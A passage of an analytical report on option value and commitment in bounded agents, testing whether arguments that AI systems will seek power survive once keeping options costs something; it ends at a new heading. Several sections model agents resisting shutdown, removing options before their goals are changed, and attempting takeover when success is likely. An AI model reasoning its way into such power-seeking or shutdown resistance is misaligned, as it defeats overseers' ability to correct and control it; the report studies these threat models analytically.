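Now suppose the government will find out whether the gas is harmful in time to remove it for $20 million. Waiting then costs only $8 million on average, so the prospect of learning is a reason not to cut emissions yet. But if the government could resell the plant for $6 million if the gas proved harmless, building would cost only $6.4 million on average, so the government should build the plant. If nobody could ever remove the gas, the government should build the plant whether or not it could resell it.

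Climate models have often supported the looser policy. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions. In a working-paper version, they adapted an empirical model and found that, for most parameter values, governments should cut emissions less now if they expect to learn more about the damage. Kolstad's *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996) found no significant effect from the accumulation of greenhouse gases.

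Sims notes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that the irreversibility of policy costs often has a larger effect than the irreversibility of environmental damage. This ranking can change in models where cutting emissions could avert a catastrophe. These results concern only how the prospect of learning changes the best policy, so a government that should cut emissions less because it expects to learn more may still need to make large cuts.

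### Why counting choices doesn't work

Under a common definition, one act keeps more options open than another if it leaves every later choice the other leaves and at least one more. Narain and colleagues found this too restrictive. They consider a firm that buys machines now and hires workers later, once it knows the price of its product. The number of machines doesn't change how many workers it can hire, so by this definition buying machines can't affect its flexibility.

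But buying machines affects how much the firm can vary its output. Suppose machines can do the same work as people, output is the square root of the total number of machines and workers, and the firm can hire up to nine workers. With no machines, it can produce anything from 0 to 3 units, but with 16 machines it can produce only between 4 and 5. If every worker needed a machine, though, a firm with no machines could produce nothing, and buying some would make it more flexible. The agent therefore needs to know what its choices would let it achieve. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a later paper by Narain and colleagues, shows that the irreversibility effect holds if information is worth more to a more flexible agent.

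Any agent choosing between sets of options has to consider what the options are worth and what it will learn before it chooses among them. Suppose that developing the site now would make twenty later uses possible, each worth 10, while preserving it would leave only the choice between keeping it and developing it for 10. Developing now leaves ten times as many options, but having all twenty is worth no more than having one. If *b* is below 8 and the government will learn what the site is worth, the government should still preserve the site.

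## Why a limited agent may want fewer options

An ideal agent can ignore any option it doesn't want, so extra options never hurt it. People who expect AI systems to keep their options open can answer most arguments for closing them by saying that a capable enough agent will ignore the options it doesn't want. This reply assumes that ignoring an option takes no effort, that the agent can trust itself not to use it, and that nobody else will treat the agent differently for having it.

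### Menus that take effort to read

Kreps's theory of menus leaves out the effort of choosing and assumes a preference for flexibility, meaning that a longer menu is never worse. Its other main axiom is that if some items add nothing to a menu, they also add nothing to a longer version of it. Suppose that in every mood, a diner likes either steak or fish at least as much as chicken. Chicken then adds nothing to a menu of steak and fish, or to a menu of steak, fish and soup.

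In *The price of flexibility*, Ortoleva (2013) described an agent that may prefer a shorter menu because choosing takes thought. Ortoleva's 2008 working paper gives the example of a customer comparing three phone companies that differ only in their plans. Company A offers three plans, B offers those and three more, and C offers 40, including all of B's. The customer may prefer B to A for the wider choice, but B to C because comparing 40 plans is too much work.

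Suppose each plan is worth a random amount between $0 and $100 to the customer. The customer can find out how much only by reading the plan, which takes $1 worth of effort. The last two columns of the table subtract this effort.

| Company | Plans | Average value of the best plan | Customer reads every plan | Customer stops at the first plan worth $86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | $75 | $72 | $72 |
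| B | 6 | $86 | $80 | $81 |
| C | 40 | $98 | $58 | $86 |

A customer who reads everything should choose B, even though C offers every plan that B does.

Ortoleva's central axiom is thinking aversion. If an agent would prefer a single item to a menu when ignoring the effort of choosing, it must still prefer the item when that effort counts, because a single item requires no thought.

To state this axiom, Ortoleva has to separate how much an agent values a menu's contents from how much it dislikes thinking. Suppose the customer has to pick one plan from B and one from C, and a coin toss will then decide which of the two they get. Changing the odds slightly in C's favour doesn't change how much the customer has to think. A customer who welcomes the change must therefore consider C's contents better, even if they would rather choose from B alone.

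In the simplest case, an agent that satisfies Ortoleva's axioms values a menu *M* at

Σₛ *p*(*s*) maxᵧ *u*(*y*, *s*) − *C*(*M*)

where *p*(*s*) is the probability that the agent will turn out to have tastes *s*, *u*(*y*, *s*) is how much it would then like item *y* on the menu, and *C*(*M*) is the expected cost of thinking. The first part is Kreps's theory. The cost may include both searching the menu and working out one's own tastes. For example, a diner has to know what they are in the mood for to choose between steak and fish, but not to choose between a good steak and a bad one. A longer menu can even be easier to choose from. If a restaurant added ten million dollars to its wine list, nobody would need to think about the wine.

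The reply that a strong agent can ignore unwanted options is partly right here. The customer in the last column of the table does best with C, because they stop reading once they find a good plan. Ergin and Sarver (2010) studied an agent that chooses how much to think in this way in *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation*. Ortoleva points out that such an agent never prefers a smaller menu unless it has a reason other than effort, such as temptation.

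But stopping early helps less if a menu contains many bad options that look like good ones. Suppose C offers B's six plans and 34 worthless ones, and the customer can't tell them apart without reading them. A customer who takes the first plan worth at least $66 ends up with about $65 on average, compared with $81 at B. This customer would pay up to $16 for a list of the six real plans, which is why Gallow's curated list can be worth having. An agent that could recognise worthless plans at a glance would pay nothing for it.

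### Temptation

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gave a different reason for wanting a smaller menu in *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001). Under their main axiom, combining two menus gives a menu that is no better than the better one and no worse than the worse one. For Kreps, the combined menu is never worse than either.

In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, each item has a value *u* by the agent's considered standards and a temptation value *v*. A menu is worth

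max(*u* + *v*) − max *v*

where each maximum is over the items on the menu. Consider the smoker who is trying to quit. Not smoking has a *u* of 10 and a *v* of 0, while smoking has a *u* of 4. If the smoker throws the packet away, the menu contains only not smoking and is worth 10.

If the packet stays in the drawer and the *v* of smoking is 3, the smoker resists but the menu is worth only 7. If *v* is 8, the smoker gives in and the menu is worth 4. Getting rid of the packet makes the smoker better off even if they would have resisted, because resisting is unpleasant.

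This smoker already knows which choice is better, so greater intelligence doesn't help, but freedom from temptation does. If every item has the same *v*, the formula reduces to the highest *u* on the menu, and a longer menu can't be worse. An AI system with stable goals may not have the smoker's problem, and Omohundro expected that systems able to rewrite themselves would remove this kind of inconsistency. But a system that expects someone to change its goals is in a similar position to the smoker. It may later use an option in a way it now considers bad, so it could have a reason to remove the option first.

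### Plans that rule things out

Philosophers have argued that limited agents need to ignore most of their options most of the time. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman treated an intention as a commitment, not just a strong desire. Someone who has decided to go to a meeting stops weighing other ways to spend the afternoon and starts working out how to get there.

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this into a design for an artificial agent whose plans serve as a filter. When a new option appears, the agent first checks whether it is compatible with what it already intends to do, and considers it if so. The agent normally ignores incompatible options, but an override can make it consider one anyway if it looks important enough.

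Their example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computers. Rosie sets out to fix a faulty screen and brings a new picture tube. On arrival, it finds that someone has turned the contrast down. It should reconsider, since turning the contrast up is much cheaper than fitting a tube. Suppose instead that the old tube is faulty but repairable. If repair is only slightly better than replacement and comparing them takes a long time, Rosie should fit the new tube and go on to its next job.

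Rosie can't avoid every mistake of this kind, because reconsidering less readily would save time but miss more opportunities. To identify every case where reconsidering is worthwhile, a filter would have to work out the result of the deliberation in advance, and then Rosie wouldn't need to deliberate at all. Bratman and colleagues therefore expect useful filters to be imperfect. They may let through some options that conflict with the agent's plans and block some that don't.

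Options that are filtered out remain available. Rosie could still repair the old tube, but the design works because Rosie can usually leave such options alone. Bratman and colleagues' argument therefore implies that a limited agent shouldn't give up much for options that its plans will make it ignore, though not that it should destroy options it doesn't plan to use.

Greater computing power can't always make filtering easy, either. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm studied how an agent should divide its thinking time among the actions it could take. They proved that this problem is NP-hard even when evaluating each action is extremely simple, so no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) shows that deciding when to think is only polynomially harder than the planning itself,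 but it concludes that an exact solution is still impractical and turns to approximations. A capable agent can find good rough filters, but working out the best one may take more effort than it saves.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a simulated world called Tileworld to test designs like Rosie's. An agent scores points by pushing tiles into holes on a grid while avoiding obstacles. Holes keep appearing and disappearing, so the agent has to decide whether to continue towards its chosen hole or reconsider.

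In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simpler version to test three ways of making that decision. According to Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, a cautious agent reconsidered at every tick of the clock, a middling one after a fixed number of ticks, and a bold one only when it had finished what it was doing. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they didn't waste time reconsidering plans that still worked. Cautious agents did best when the world changed very fast.

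The result also depends on how long thinking takes. Suppose an agent heads for a hole ten steps away, and each step takes one tick. If the hole vanishes, the agent can always choose another one ten steps away. A bold agent plans once and finds out on arrival whether the hole is still there. A cautious agent stops to think before every step.

| Time to think | Chance per tick that the hole vanishes | Holes filled by bold agent in 1,000 ticks | Holes filled by cautious agent in 1,000 ticks |
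|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 90 | 95 |
| None | 10% | 35 | 54 |
| 0.1 ticks | 1% | 89 | 86 |
| 0.1 ticks | 10% | 34 | 45 |
| 1 tick | 1% | 81 | 45 |
| 1 tick | 10% | 29 | 13 |

When thinking takes no time, the cautious agent always does better. When it takes a tenth of a tick, the bold agent does better in the slow world and the cautious one in the fast world. When it takes a whole tick, the cautious agent moves so slowly that it does worse in both worlds. Reconsidering therefore helps in a fast-changing world only if the agent can do it quickly.

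In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the experiment in a more complicated Tileworld, where agents also had to refuel, build stockpiles and match the shapes of tiles to holes. She compared 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change and ran each combination 51 times. The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate of change, though the difference wasn't statistically significant at the slowest or fastest rate. Beyond a certain level, more commitment stopped helping.

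As the world sped up, the advantage of commitment first grew and then shrank. Pollack's explanation is that an agent in a faster world has more options and less time to think about them, so it saves more by ignoring most of them. But it also completes a smaller share of its tasks, so missing a good opportunity does more harm.

Unlike Kinny and Georgeff, Pollack found no rate of change at which the cautious agent clearly did better. This may be because her committed agents could still react to an important enough event, while Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents had to finish their current plan first. These are early results from an artificial world, but they show that an agent can do better overall by ignoring options, even though some of them would have been improvements.

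Later researchers looked for better rules for when to reconsider. Cariani objects to fixed schedules because the passage of time is a poor guide to whether anything relevant has changed. But comparing how desirable each option is overall may take as much work as the deliberation the agent is trying to avoid. As a compromise, he suggests that the agent look for a single feature it can check with almost no effort. For example, an agent heading for a hole worth 5 points could ignore a new hole worth 6 but stop to think about one worth 50, without first working out how hard the new hole would be to fill.

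### When planning becomes cheap

An agent that can deliberate with almost no effort has little need for a separate filter. Cariani accepts this but doubts that all planning will become that easy. His examples include choosing when to change the subject of a conversation and deciding how to finish a half-written script.

Experiments with language models also suggest that constant replanning can do harm, even when it uses up no time. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's Llama 3.3 in the survival game Crafter and on a network search task. Both environments paused while the model was thinking. It did best when it planned at intermediate intervals, and worse when it planned before every action or never planned. In the network task, the version that planned before every action backtracked most often, which suggests that it kept changing its plan.

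Paglieri and colleagues then trained a much smaller model to decide when to plan. It scored slightly higher than the larger model in Crafter (0.387 compared with 0.379) and produced 85% less text. This supports the reply that capable agents can learn to ignore what they don't need.

*PilotRL* (2025) found no harm from constant planning. On the BabyAI tasks, its model succeeded about 15% less often when it updated its plan every five steps instead of every step. But the developers had trained it to plan at every step, which gave that schedule an advantage. The models in both studies are also weak by current standards, so neither result settles how often a stronger agent should replan.

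Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, worked out mathematically what happens as planning gets cheaper. An agent whose plan breaks down can repair it, make a new one or give up. A new plan may be better, but it usually changes more actions, which causes trouble for people and systems that were relying on the old plan. Tewari's model treats this trouble as a cost to the agent for each action it changes. Repairing a plan is at least as good as replacing it if the cost per change is at least

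(quality lost by repairing + cost of repairing − cost of replanning) / (extra actions changed by replanning)

Suppose a repaired plan is worth 5 points less than a new one, and that repairing takes 1 point off the agent's score and replanning takes off 2. If replanning changes 16 actions and repairing changes 2, the agent should repair the plan when each changed action takes off at least 4/14 of a point, or about 0.29. If the replanning itself takes off nothing, this threshold rises to 6/14, or about 0.43.

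Tewari also considers an agent that faces repeated disruptions. If every revision takes a fixed amount of effort, the agent should sometimes continue with a plan it would never choose if it were starting afresh, just as it can make sense to keep a loss-making mine open. If replanning takes no effort, the only reason in the model to stick to a plan is that others depend on it. When nobody does, the agent should replan after every disturbance, unless small repairs also take no effort.

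### How losing a move can help

Other agents can also make an option harmful, even to an agent that reasons perfectly and has complete self-control. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain power over an opponent by giving up some of its own options. If the opponent knows that the bargainer can give in, having that option weakens the bargainer.

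Suppose an army holds an island and has a bridge behind it. An attacker decides whether to invade, and the defender then decides whether to fight or retreat across the bridge. Both sides know the payoffs.

| What happens | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker stays away | 10 | 0 |
| The attacker invades and the defender retreats | 4 | 6 |
| The attacker invades and the defender fights | 1 | −3 |

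After an invasion, the defender prefers retreating, which is worth 4, to fighting, which is worth 1. The attacker can predict this, so it invades and gets 6. If the defender destroys the bridge while the attacker is watching, an invasion would lead to a fight, which is worth −3 to the attacker, so the attacker stays away. The defender gets 10 instead of 4 because it has lost the ability to retreat.

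Good's theorem and the simpler result about extra alternatives don't apply here, because they assume that an unused option does no harm. The defender can refuse to use the bridge, but by then the attacker has already invaded because it was there.

A resolute defender, which always sticks to its original plan, might still be able to keep the bridge by planning to fight any invader. If the attacker knew this, it would stay away and the defender would get 10. But a resolute defender that looks ordinary gets invaded, fights and ends up with 1. An attacker can verify that the bridge has been destroyed more easily than it can verify that the defender is resolute.

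Destroying the bridge can also go wrong. If the attacker doesn't find out, it will still invade, expecting a retreat, and the defender will get 1 instead of 4. Even an attacker that does find out may invade by mistake. If the chance of this is *q*, the defender's expected payoff without the bridge is 10 − 9*q*, so destroying it is worthwhile only if *q* is below two-thirds.

Proponents of the power-seeking argument could point out that being able to destroy the bridge is itself an option, worth 6 to the defender. This is true, and it gives an agent a reason to acquire ways of binding itself. But the defender gains only by using this option, which leaves it with fewer options than before. More power could even make the defender worse off. If it could rebuild the bridge during an invasion, destroying the bridge would no longer deter the attacker, and the defender would again get 4.

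The attacker can use the same tactic. If it makes turning back impossible before the defender has destroyed the bridge, the defender knows that an invasion is certain and does best by keeping the bridge and retreating. Each side therefore wants to commit first. If both commit at the same time, they have to fight, and their payoffs are 1 and −3.

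## Does the power-seeking result survive when options cost something?

Tarsney ends his paper by leaving others to work out how likely an agent with random goals is to seek power when it has only a limited chance of success and would lose a lot by failing. The theorems leave out what an agent gives up to keep its options open, but the calculations below add this to simple versions of their models. These calculations are new to this report, although they use the papers' assumptions where possible.

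Unless stated otherwise, each option's value to the agent is drawn independently and uniformly at random from between 0 and 1. Costs are on the same scale, so a cost of 0.01 is a hundredth of the highest value an option can have.

### Buying one more option

Suppose an agent has to pay for its options before it finds out what they are worth, and will later use the best one. As with POWER, the best of *k* options is worth *k*/(*k* + 1) on average, so one more option adds

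(*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2) − *k*/(*k* + 1) = 1/((*k* + 1)(*k* + 2))

The first option adds 1/2 to the agent's expected payoff, the second 1/6 and the ninth 1/90. If each costs 0.01, the agent should buy the ninth, which adds about 0.011, but not the tenth, which adds about 0.009. With nine options, its expected payoff after costs is 0.9 − 0.09 = 0.81.

Reducing the price a hundredfold, to 0.0001, increases the number of options the agent buys only elevenfold, from nine to 99. An agent with nine options already expects 0.9, and no option is worth more than 1, so it would give up at most 0.1 for an unlimited number of extra options.

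Costs therefore weaken some kinds of power-seeking much more than others. If being shut down is worth nothing to an agent, staying switched on gives it its first option, and it should give up a lot for that but very little for a hundredth option. So an agent might resist shutdown but have no interest in accumulating options without limit. The third thesis in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* requires something closer to unlimited accumulation. An agent that already knows what every option is worth has even less reason to collect them, since it needs only the best one.

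A defender of the power-seeking argument can reply that these numbers depend on capping the value of an option at 1, because the agent then soon has something close to the best possible. Suppose instead that values follow an exponential distribution, which has no maximum but makes high values rare. If the average value is 1, the best of *k* options is worth 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k* on average, and one more option adds 1/(*k* + 1). The table compares three distributions, all with an average of 1.

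| Distribution of the options' values | Average value of the best of 100 | Options worth buying at 0.01 each |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 2 | 1.98 | 13 |
| Exponential | 5.19 | 100 |
| Power law, where the chance of a value above *v* is 1/(4*v*²) for *v* of at least 1/2 | 8.87 | about 1,960 |

(The hundredth option in the exponential case only breaks even.) The reply is good. If a few possibilities would be far better for the agent than the rest, it should keep a great many options open even when each one costs something.

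Tarsney's distinction between agents that are easy and hard to please has a similar effect, even with a cap. Suppose each option has a 1% chance of being worth 1 to a hard-to-please agent, a 99% chance of being worth 1 to an easy-to-please agent, and is otherwise worthless. If the hard-to-please agent already has k options, one more adds 0.01 × 0.99ᵏ in expected value. At a price of 0.001 per option, it buys 230, while the easy-to-please agent buys two. At 0.02, the hard-to-please agent buys none, because even the first option adds only 0.01, but the easy-to-please agent still buys one.

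### Paying with time

Delay is a cost that almost every agent faces. Suppose a robot can settle immediately in a state where it can stay forever, or spend *T* steps without any reward to reach a junction with two such states. The first state is worth 1/2 on average and the better of the other two is worth 2/3. If γ is the discount factor, the delay is worthwhile on average only if

γᵀ × 2/3 > 1/2, or γᵀ > 3/4

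The same condition determines whether most goals favour the delay. A robot that knows its goal will wait if the first state is worth less to it than γᵀ times the better of the other two. The first state's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the chance that the robot waits is γᵀ × 2/3, which is more than half when γᵀ is above 3/4.

At γ = 0.9, a two-step delay reduces a reward to 81% of its value and a three-step delay reduces it to 73%, so the robot should wait at most two steps. The table gives the longest worthwhile delay for other cases.

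| Discount factor | To reach 2 options | To reach 10 options | To reach unlimited options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
| 0.99 | 28 steps | 59 steps | 68 steps |
| 0.999 | 287 steps | 597 steps | 692 steps |

Patience matters much more here than the number of options. The least patient robot won't wait seven steps even for an unlimited number of options, but the most patient one will wait hundreds of steps for just one extra option.

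We therefore need to know how far ahead AI systems will look. In an essay on when an AI system would seek power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a system with ten minutes to finish a coding task. Breaking into other computers might help in principle, but the system may not have time. He thinks many useful tasks are too short to encourage large-scale power-seeking. Others, such as helping a company grow over five years, need longer horizons. Training could also produce a system with no time limit on its concerns, even if its designers didn't intend this.

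Turner and colleagues' Theorem 6.13 covers agents that maximise their long-run average reward, which a one-off cost doesn't change. Suppose such an agent can pay 1,000 once to raise its reward from 1/2 to 2/3 at every step. It would need 6,000 steps to recover the cost, but it would pay 1,000 or even a billion. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 values the extra 1/6 per step at 1/6 ÷ 0.01, or about 16.7, so it shouldn't pay more than that. With a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is about 1.7.

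Turner and colleagues partly close this gap. They prove that POWER changes continuously with the discount factor, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. How close depends on the environment. For the robot to accept a delay of 1,000 steps, for example, γ would have to be above 0.9997. They leave a similar result about which actions are optimal to future work. Their Proposition 6.9 does cover impatient agents, but it requires the larger set of futures to contain a copy of the smaller one with the same timing. There is no such copy if the robot has to wait longer for the larger set.

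*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, shows how much the best way to seek POWER depends on the agent's patience. In a predictable world with independent random rewards, an agent at γ = 0 gets the most POWER by moving to whichever state has the most possible next states. At γ = 1, if the agent can stay where it is, no other action leads to more POWER. An agent that loses nothing by waiting can therefore keep its options open by doing nothing, and for the same reason an investor who loses nothing by waiting never invests.

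### Take or Wait with a daily charge

In Gallow's game, an agent takes today's prize or waits for tomorrow's, with no penalty for waiting. We can extend the game to an unlimited number of prizes and add a penalty *c* for each day the agent waits. The agent knows from the start how much it values every prize.

Suppose the first prize is worth *v*. A prize *t* days away is better only if it is worth more than *v* + *ct*. The chance that it isn't is *v* + *ct*, or 1 if that sum is above 1. The agent takes the first prize if no later one is better. We can find the probability of this by multiplying the chances for all the later prizes and averaging over *v*:

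chance of taking the first prize = ∫₀¹ Πₜ min(1, *v* + *ct*) d*v*

where the product runs over *t* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. At a charge of 0.5, for instance, only the second prize can ever beat the first, and it does so one time in eight.

The last column of the table is for an agent that learns a prize's value only on the day it appears. If today's prize is worth *v*, one more day improves on it by (1 − *v*)²/2 on average. The agent waits when this improvement is more than *c*, which happens when *v* is below 1 − √(2*c*).

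| Charge per day | Chance of waiting on the first day if the agent knows every prize | Chance of waiting if each prize is a surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 87% | 86% |
| 0.05 | 71% | 68% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 41% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 0% |

With no charge, the agent waits forever and never takes a prize, because a better one is always on the way. With a charge of 0.1, only the next nine prizes can affect its choice, even though an unlimited number follow.

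An agent that knows every prize becomes more likely to take the first one than to wait once the charge for waiting exceeds about 0.14, a little under 30% of the average prize's value. The bias towards more choices that Gallow found is therefore fairly robust, since it survives a small charge, but a substantial one can reverse it.

### Costs that most goals share

All the agents in these examples dislike incurring costs. Gallow would ask how we know that if we know nothing about what they want. Turner and colleagues avoid the problem because when they shuffle a goal's rewards, they shuffle any costs too.

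Suppose a robot can go through a left door to a single state where it can stay, or a right door to two such states. Going through either door takes one step, and going through the right one subtracts 3 from its reward. At γ = 0.9, a reward of *r* at every later step is worth 9*r* at the door. The robot should go right only if the better state on the right gives at least 1/3 more reward per step than the state on the left. This is true for 35% of goals.

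Proposition 6.9 still applies to this robot, because everything the robot could do on the left has a copy on the right. The proposition implies that going right is better for most goals. This is because it counts shuffled goals, and for every one with the charge on the right door, another has it on the left. Going right is better for 35% of goals when the right door has the charge and for 90% when the left door costs 3 and the right one is free, which averages to about 62%. But someone who knows that the charge is on the right door should expect the robot to go left.

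The instrumental convergence thesis itself gives us a reason to expect the door with more options to use more resources, even if we know nothing about the agent's goals. If money, energy and computing power are useful for almost any goal, then an agent that uses them to keep an option open gives up something useful for almost any goal. This is a loss even for an agent that doesn't dislike using resources for its own sake. A paperclip maker that builds a spare factory has less steel for paperclips, and a machine that calculates digits of π has fewer processors for the calculation if it sets some aside for emergencies.

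So convergent usefulness implies convergent cost. This partly answers Gallow, because it requires no assumptions about desires beyond those that supporters of the power-seeking argument already make. It also means they can't treat the costs of options as arbitrary while treating the benefits of resources as nearly universal. Convergent cost is one reason real choices rarely fit Tarsney's first two propositions.

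To see how much an agent should spend, suppose it has *n* units of some resource and each option uses up one. Its final payoff is the value of its best option multiplied by the share of the resource it has left:

*k*/(*k* + 1) × (1 − *k*/*n*)

With 20 units, the agent does best with four options, which use a fifth of its resources. With 100 units it should keep nine, and with 10,000 it should keep 99, which use about 1% of its resources. Richer agents therefore keep more options open but use a smaller share of their resources to do so. This is only partly reassuring, because 1% of a very large stock could still be a lot to everyone else.

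The argument also applies only to options that use up more resources than they bring in. A factory that builds more factories can repay its cost many times over. Bostrom's self-copying space probe is an extreme case, since its owner gives up nothing for almost all the resources it collects. An agent has a reason to take such opportunities for the income, regardless of how they affect its options.

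Even when an extra option is worth more on average than what agents give up for it, most agents may not want it. Turner and colleagues use the detour described earlier, through a junction that offers a third lasting state, to show that it isn't true by definition that optimal agents seek POWER. The junction raises the average payoff from 2/3 to 3/4, but only the one-third of agents that prefer the extra state gain anything, an average of 1/4 each.

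If choosing the junction reduces an agent's reward by *c* at every later step, the agent will choose it only if the third state is better than both the others by more than *c*. The chance of this is (1 − *c*)³/3.

| Charge per step | Average payoff by the direct route | Average payoff through the junction, after the charge | Agents that choose the junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 33% |
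| 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 24% |

At a charge of 0.05, the junction is still the better route on average, but 71% of agents avoid it. This is because, as Turner and colleagues explain, POWER depends on the mean payoff over all goals, whereas the chance that an action is optimal is more like a median. A few agents that gain a lot can raise the mean without affecting what most agents do.

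Those few goals may be the ones that matter to someone worried about catastrophe. Tarsney says that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about, and the same could be said of 24%. But the argument is then about an unusual group of goals, so it no longer supports the claim that agents will seek power almost regardless of what they want.

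### Whether retargetability solves the problem

Turner and Tadepalli extended the theorems to agents that choose far from optimally. One such agent draws a few options at random and picks the best of them, which is a reasonable model of an agent that can't examine every option. A more general result, Theorem A.13, covers any agent whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes. Limited deliberation alone therefore doesn't remove the tendency to seek power.

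Costs are harder to deal with. These results require the larger set of outcomes to contain copies of the smaller one. The formal definition also requires that swapping two outcomes' utilities produces another goal in the set under consideration. If we consider only agents that lose something by spending resources, some swaps fail this requirement because they would produce an agent that gains by spending.

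Small costs weaken the result only slightly. In Turner and Tadepalli's simplified Pac-Man, where the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, four of the six possible goals favour survival. If staying alive costs the player fewer than 5 points, the same four goals still favour it.

| Points lost by staying alive | Goals that favour survival, out of six |
|---|---|
| Less than 5 | 4 |
| Between 5 and 10 | 2 |
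| More than 10 | 0 |

With larger costs, adding more options doesn't restore the majority preference for the larger set. For example, an agent might choose between one free option and the best of 500 others. If the 500 are also free, the agent prefers them 99.8% of the time, in line with the theorem. If access to them costs 0.6, it prefers them only about 40% of the time, and increasing the 500 to 500 million barely changes that. The best of the 500 is already worth nearly 1, or about 0.4 after the cost, so any agent that values the free option at more than 0.4 will choose it.

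Retargetability is thus a good answer to the objection that real agents don't optimise perfectly, but it does little to answer the objection that options take a lot of resources to get. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are more retargetable, but this doesn't help much either. Better methods may well produce agents that need fewer resources to get options, but that would be a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

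### When the prize is close to absolute power

Tarsney has the best reply to these arguments. Most of the calculations above concern small gains, such as having two options instead of one, but an agent might give up a great deal for near-absolute power.

Suppose an attempt to gain near-absolute power succeeds with probability *p*. Success is worth 1 and failure 0. If the agent doesn't try, it can choose the best of *k* ordinary alternatives. It makes the attempt if they are all worth less than *p*, which happens with probability *pᵏ*.

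| Chance of success | Agents that try, with 1 alternative | With 5 alternatives | With 10 alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Most agents try when success is nearly certain, even if they have plenty of good alternatives, but agents with ten alternatives almost never try when the odds are even. Agents are also less likely to try if they have to sacrifice something along the way, perhaps because they dislike deceiving people. With a 99% chance of success and ten alternatives, a sacrifice of 0.1 reduces the share that try from 90% to 31%.

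Carlsmith explains why even that sacrifice may not deter a sufficiently powerful system. If it could take over the world very easily and in many ways, it would have little reason to fear failure, and it could probably find a way that didn't involve anything it strongly disliked. Valuing control of the world slightly more than its best alternative would then be enough for it to attempt a takeover. He thinks the case for expecting AI systems to seek power is much less clear if takeover is difficult or the system has few ways to attempt it.

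The results also depend heavily on how we assume agents' goals are distributed. Suppose each of the ten alternatives has a 1% chance of being worth 1 to the agent and is otherwise worthless. About 90% of such agents have no alternative worth anything, so they will try to gain power however low their chance of success. With a 50% chance of success, the share of agents that try can be 0.1% or 90%, depending only on the assumed distribution.

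## Do firms pay for flexibility as the theory says?

Firms are easier to study than agents with random goals, because we know roughly what they want and can often observe their options and the prices that affect them. They are also bounded agents with money at stake. Their managers have limited time and money, and they make poor forecasts.

Real options theory predicts that firms will invest more slowly when prices become more uncertain, whereas the plain net present value rule predicts no change. But a firm that simply dislikes risk would also slow down, so researchers need further evidence to show that firms are responding to option value.

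### Oil and gas wells

Drilling suits this kind of test because a company can't recover the cost of a well, and the prices of contracts on future oil and gas show how uncertain traders are about future prices. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (Kellogg, 2014) compared oil drilling in Texas with the expected volatility of the oil price. Drilling responded to changes in volatility by about as much as the theory says it should, and a company that didn't respond would have lost a significant amount of money. This is some of the best evidence that firms take option value into account, because it covers both the size and the direction of their response.

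Companies drilling for natural gas in Oklahoma fell further short of the ideal. Décaire, Gilje and Taillard (2019), in *Real Option Exercise*, studied 2,853 plots where a company had already drilled one well. The company could drill more wells there at any time for as long as the first kept producing, which might be 20 to 40 years. Companies used this option on 680 of the plots between 2005 and 2016, at an average cost of about $4.7 million per well.

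Décaire and colleagues used Dixit and Pindyck's formula to calculate how much each well should have been worth before the company drilled it. On average, companies drilled when a well was worth $6.66 million, earlier than the formula's threshold of $7.08 million. Most of the wells were still profitable, with an average net present value of $1.92 million, so companies had waited longer than the plain rule requires.

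Drilling early cost the companies less than the $0.42 million difference that Décaire and colleagues describe as forgone value. Putting their averages into the formula gives a value of about $1.945 million for the option to drill later. Drilling immediately earned $1.92 million, so the loss was only about $25,000. The median gap was larger, at $0.87 million, which implies a loss of about $100,000 for an otherwise average well. Companies that drilled much too early lost more, but many drilled close enough to the best time that the mistake cost them little.

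Some of the apparent impatience may also reflect information that the formula leaves out. When a company drills, its neighbours can learn how deep it went and which chemicals it used. A typical increase (one standard deviation) in drilling on adjacent plots raised the chance that a company would drill by 11% to 38%. Companies responded most strongly to experienced neighbours, which suggests they were learning from those neighbours. They had little reason to race each other for the gas, because shale traps gas so tightly that one company's well hardly drains the next plot.

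Neighbours might also drill at the same time because they share good rock. To allow for this, Décaire and colleagues used the fact that companies tend to drill their best plots first. A company whose best plot is mediocre will probably drill it sooner than a company whose worst plot is equally good. Drilling that resulted from these rankings still made neighbours more likely to drill.

On plots with active neighbours, companies drilled 57% of wells too early if we assume they knew only how their own first well had performed. The figure falls to 44% if we assume they also learned from their neighbours. An outside observer can therefore think an agent is impatient when it actually has more information than the observer assumed.

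### Building flats among rivals

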